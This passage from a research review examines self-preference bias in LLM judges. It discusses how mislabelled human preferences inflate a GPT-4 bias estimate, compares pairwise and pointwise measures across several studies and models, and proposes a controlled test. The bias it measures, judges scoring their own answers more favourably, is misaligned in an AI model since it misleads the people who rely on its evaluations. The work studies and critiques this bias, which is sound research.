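Mistaken human labels may also inflate Wataoka and colleagues' bias figure for GPT-4. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 94.5% of cases (1,852 of 1,960). When they preferred the other answer, it agreed in only 42.5% (118 of 278). Wataoka and colleagues take the difference, 0.520, as the bias. But GPT-4's answers won far more often than they lost, so mistaken labels make up a larger share of the losses. If people picked the worse answer 5% of the time, about 103 of the 278 losses would be mislabelled wins, and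 a judge that always identified the better answer would still score 0.36 on this measure.

### Pairwise comparisons and separate scores

Almost all of this evidence comes from pairwise judging. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues left pointwise scoring for later work. Wataoka and colleagues explain that researchers tend to avoid it because showing that a judge's score is too high requires a trustworthy score for the same answer, and people find it harder to score single answers consistently than to say which of two is better. Earlier studies that used scores therefore often covered only translation and summarisation, where an automatic metric can provide a reference score.

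Raw self-preference varies as much between judges when they score texts as when they compare pairs. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the average scores that ten recent judges gave to their own texts and to those of others. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher and GPT-5.5 0.86 points higher, while Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored their own 0.67 and 0.90 points lower. These figures don't account for text quality, and the paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared after controlling for it. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 each used two adjacent scores for at least 81% of their ratings, so their small gaps are weak evidence of fairness.

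The choice of measure can change the result even within one study. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* had eight judges evaluate medical answers and calculated self-preference from ranks, from scores and from how often each judge's own answer won, and the three measures disagreed. The paper relies mainly on ranks because the win rate ignores what other judges thought of the answer, and a half-point difference in score doesn't mean the same thing from a generous judge as from a strict one. By rank, all eight judges favoured their own answers, and the two GPT models showed the largest effect. Claude Opus gave the best answers overall but had only the fourth-largest effect, at 0.97 places.

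Differences in self-preference between pairwise and scoring studies could come from the judges, the tasks or the measure as easily as from the format. Yang and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate the format either, because they describe the baseline for their five-part method as pairwise in one place and as pointwise scoring in another. A brief literature search found no study that measures self-preference in both formats while changing nothing else, so whether format affects self-preference remains unanswered.

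Showing the judge both answers together could plausibly raise or lower self-preference. When the judge's own answer is wrong, showing the right one beside it may help the judge identify an error that it might repeat when scoring its own answer alone. On open-ended tasks there may be no error to identify, and showing both answers could instead make the more familiar style stand out. In the pointwise format, a bonus for the judge's own answers raises only one of the two scores, so it doesn't cancel when the scores are compared, as a rubric's order effect can.

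This test could use the control with other models' wrong answers. The same judge would compare its own wrong answer with a right one, then compare a third model's wrong answer with the same right one. It would also score all three answers separately, without rounding. For each format, researchers could calculate how much more often the judge's own wrong answer beats the right one than the third model's does, counting a tie as half a win. Any difference between the two figures would be due to the format.
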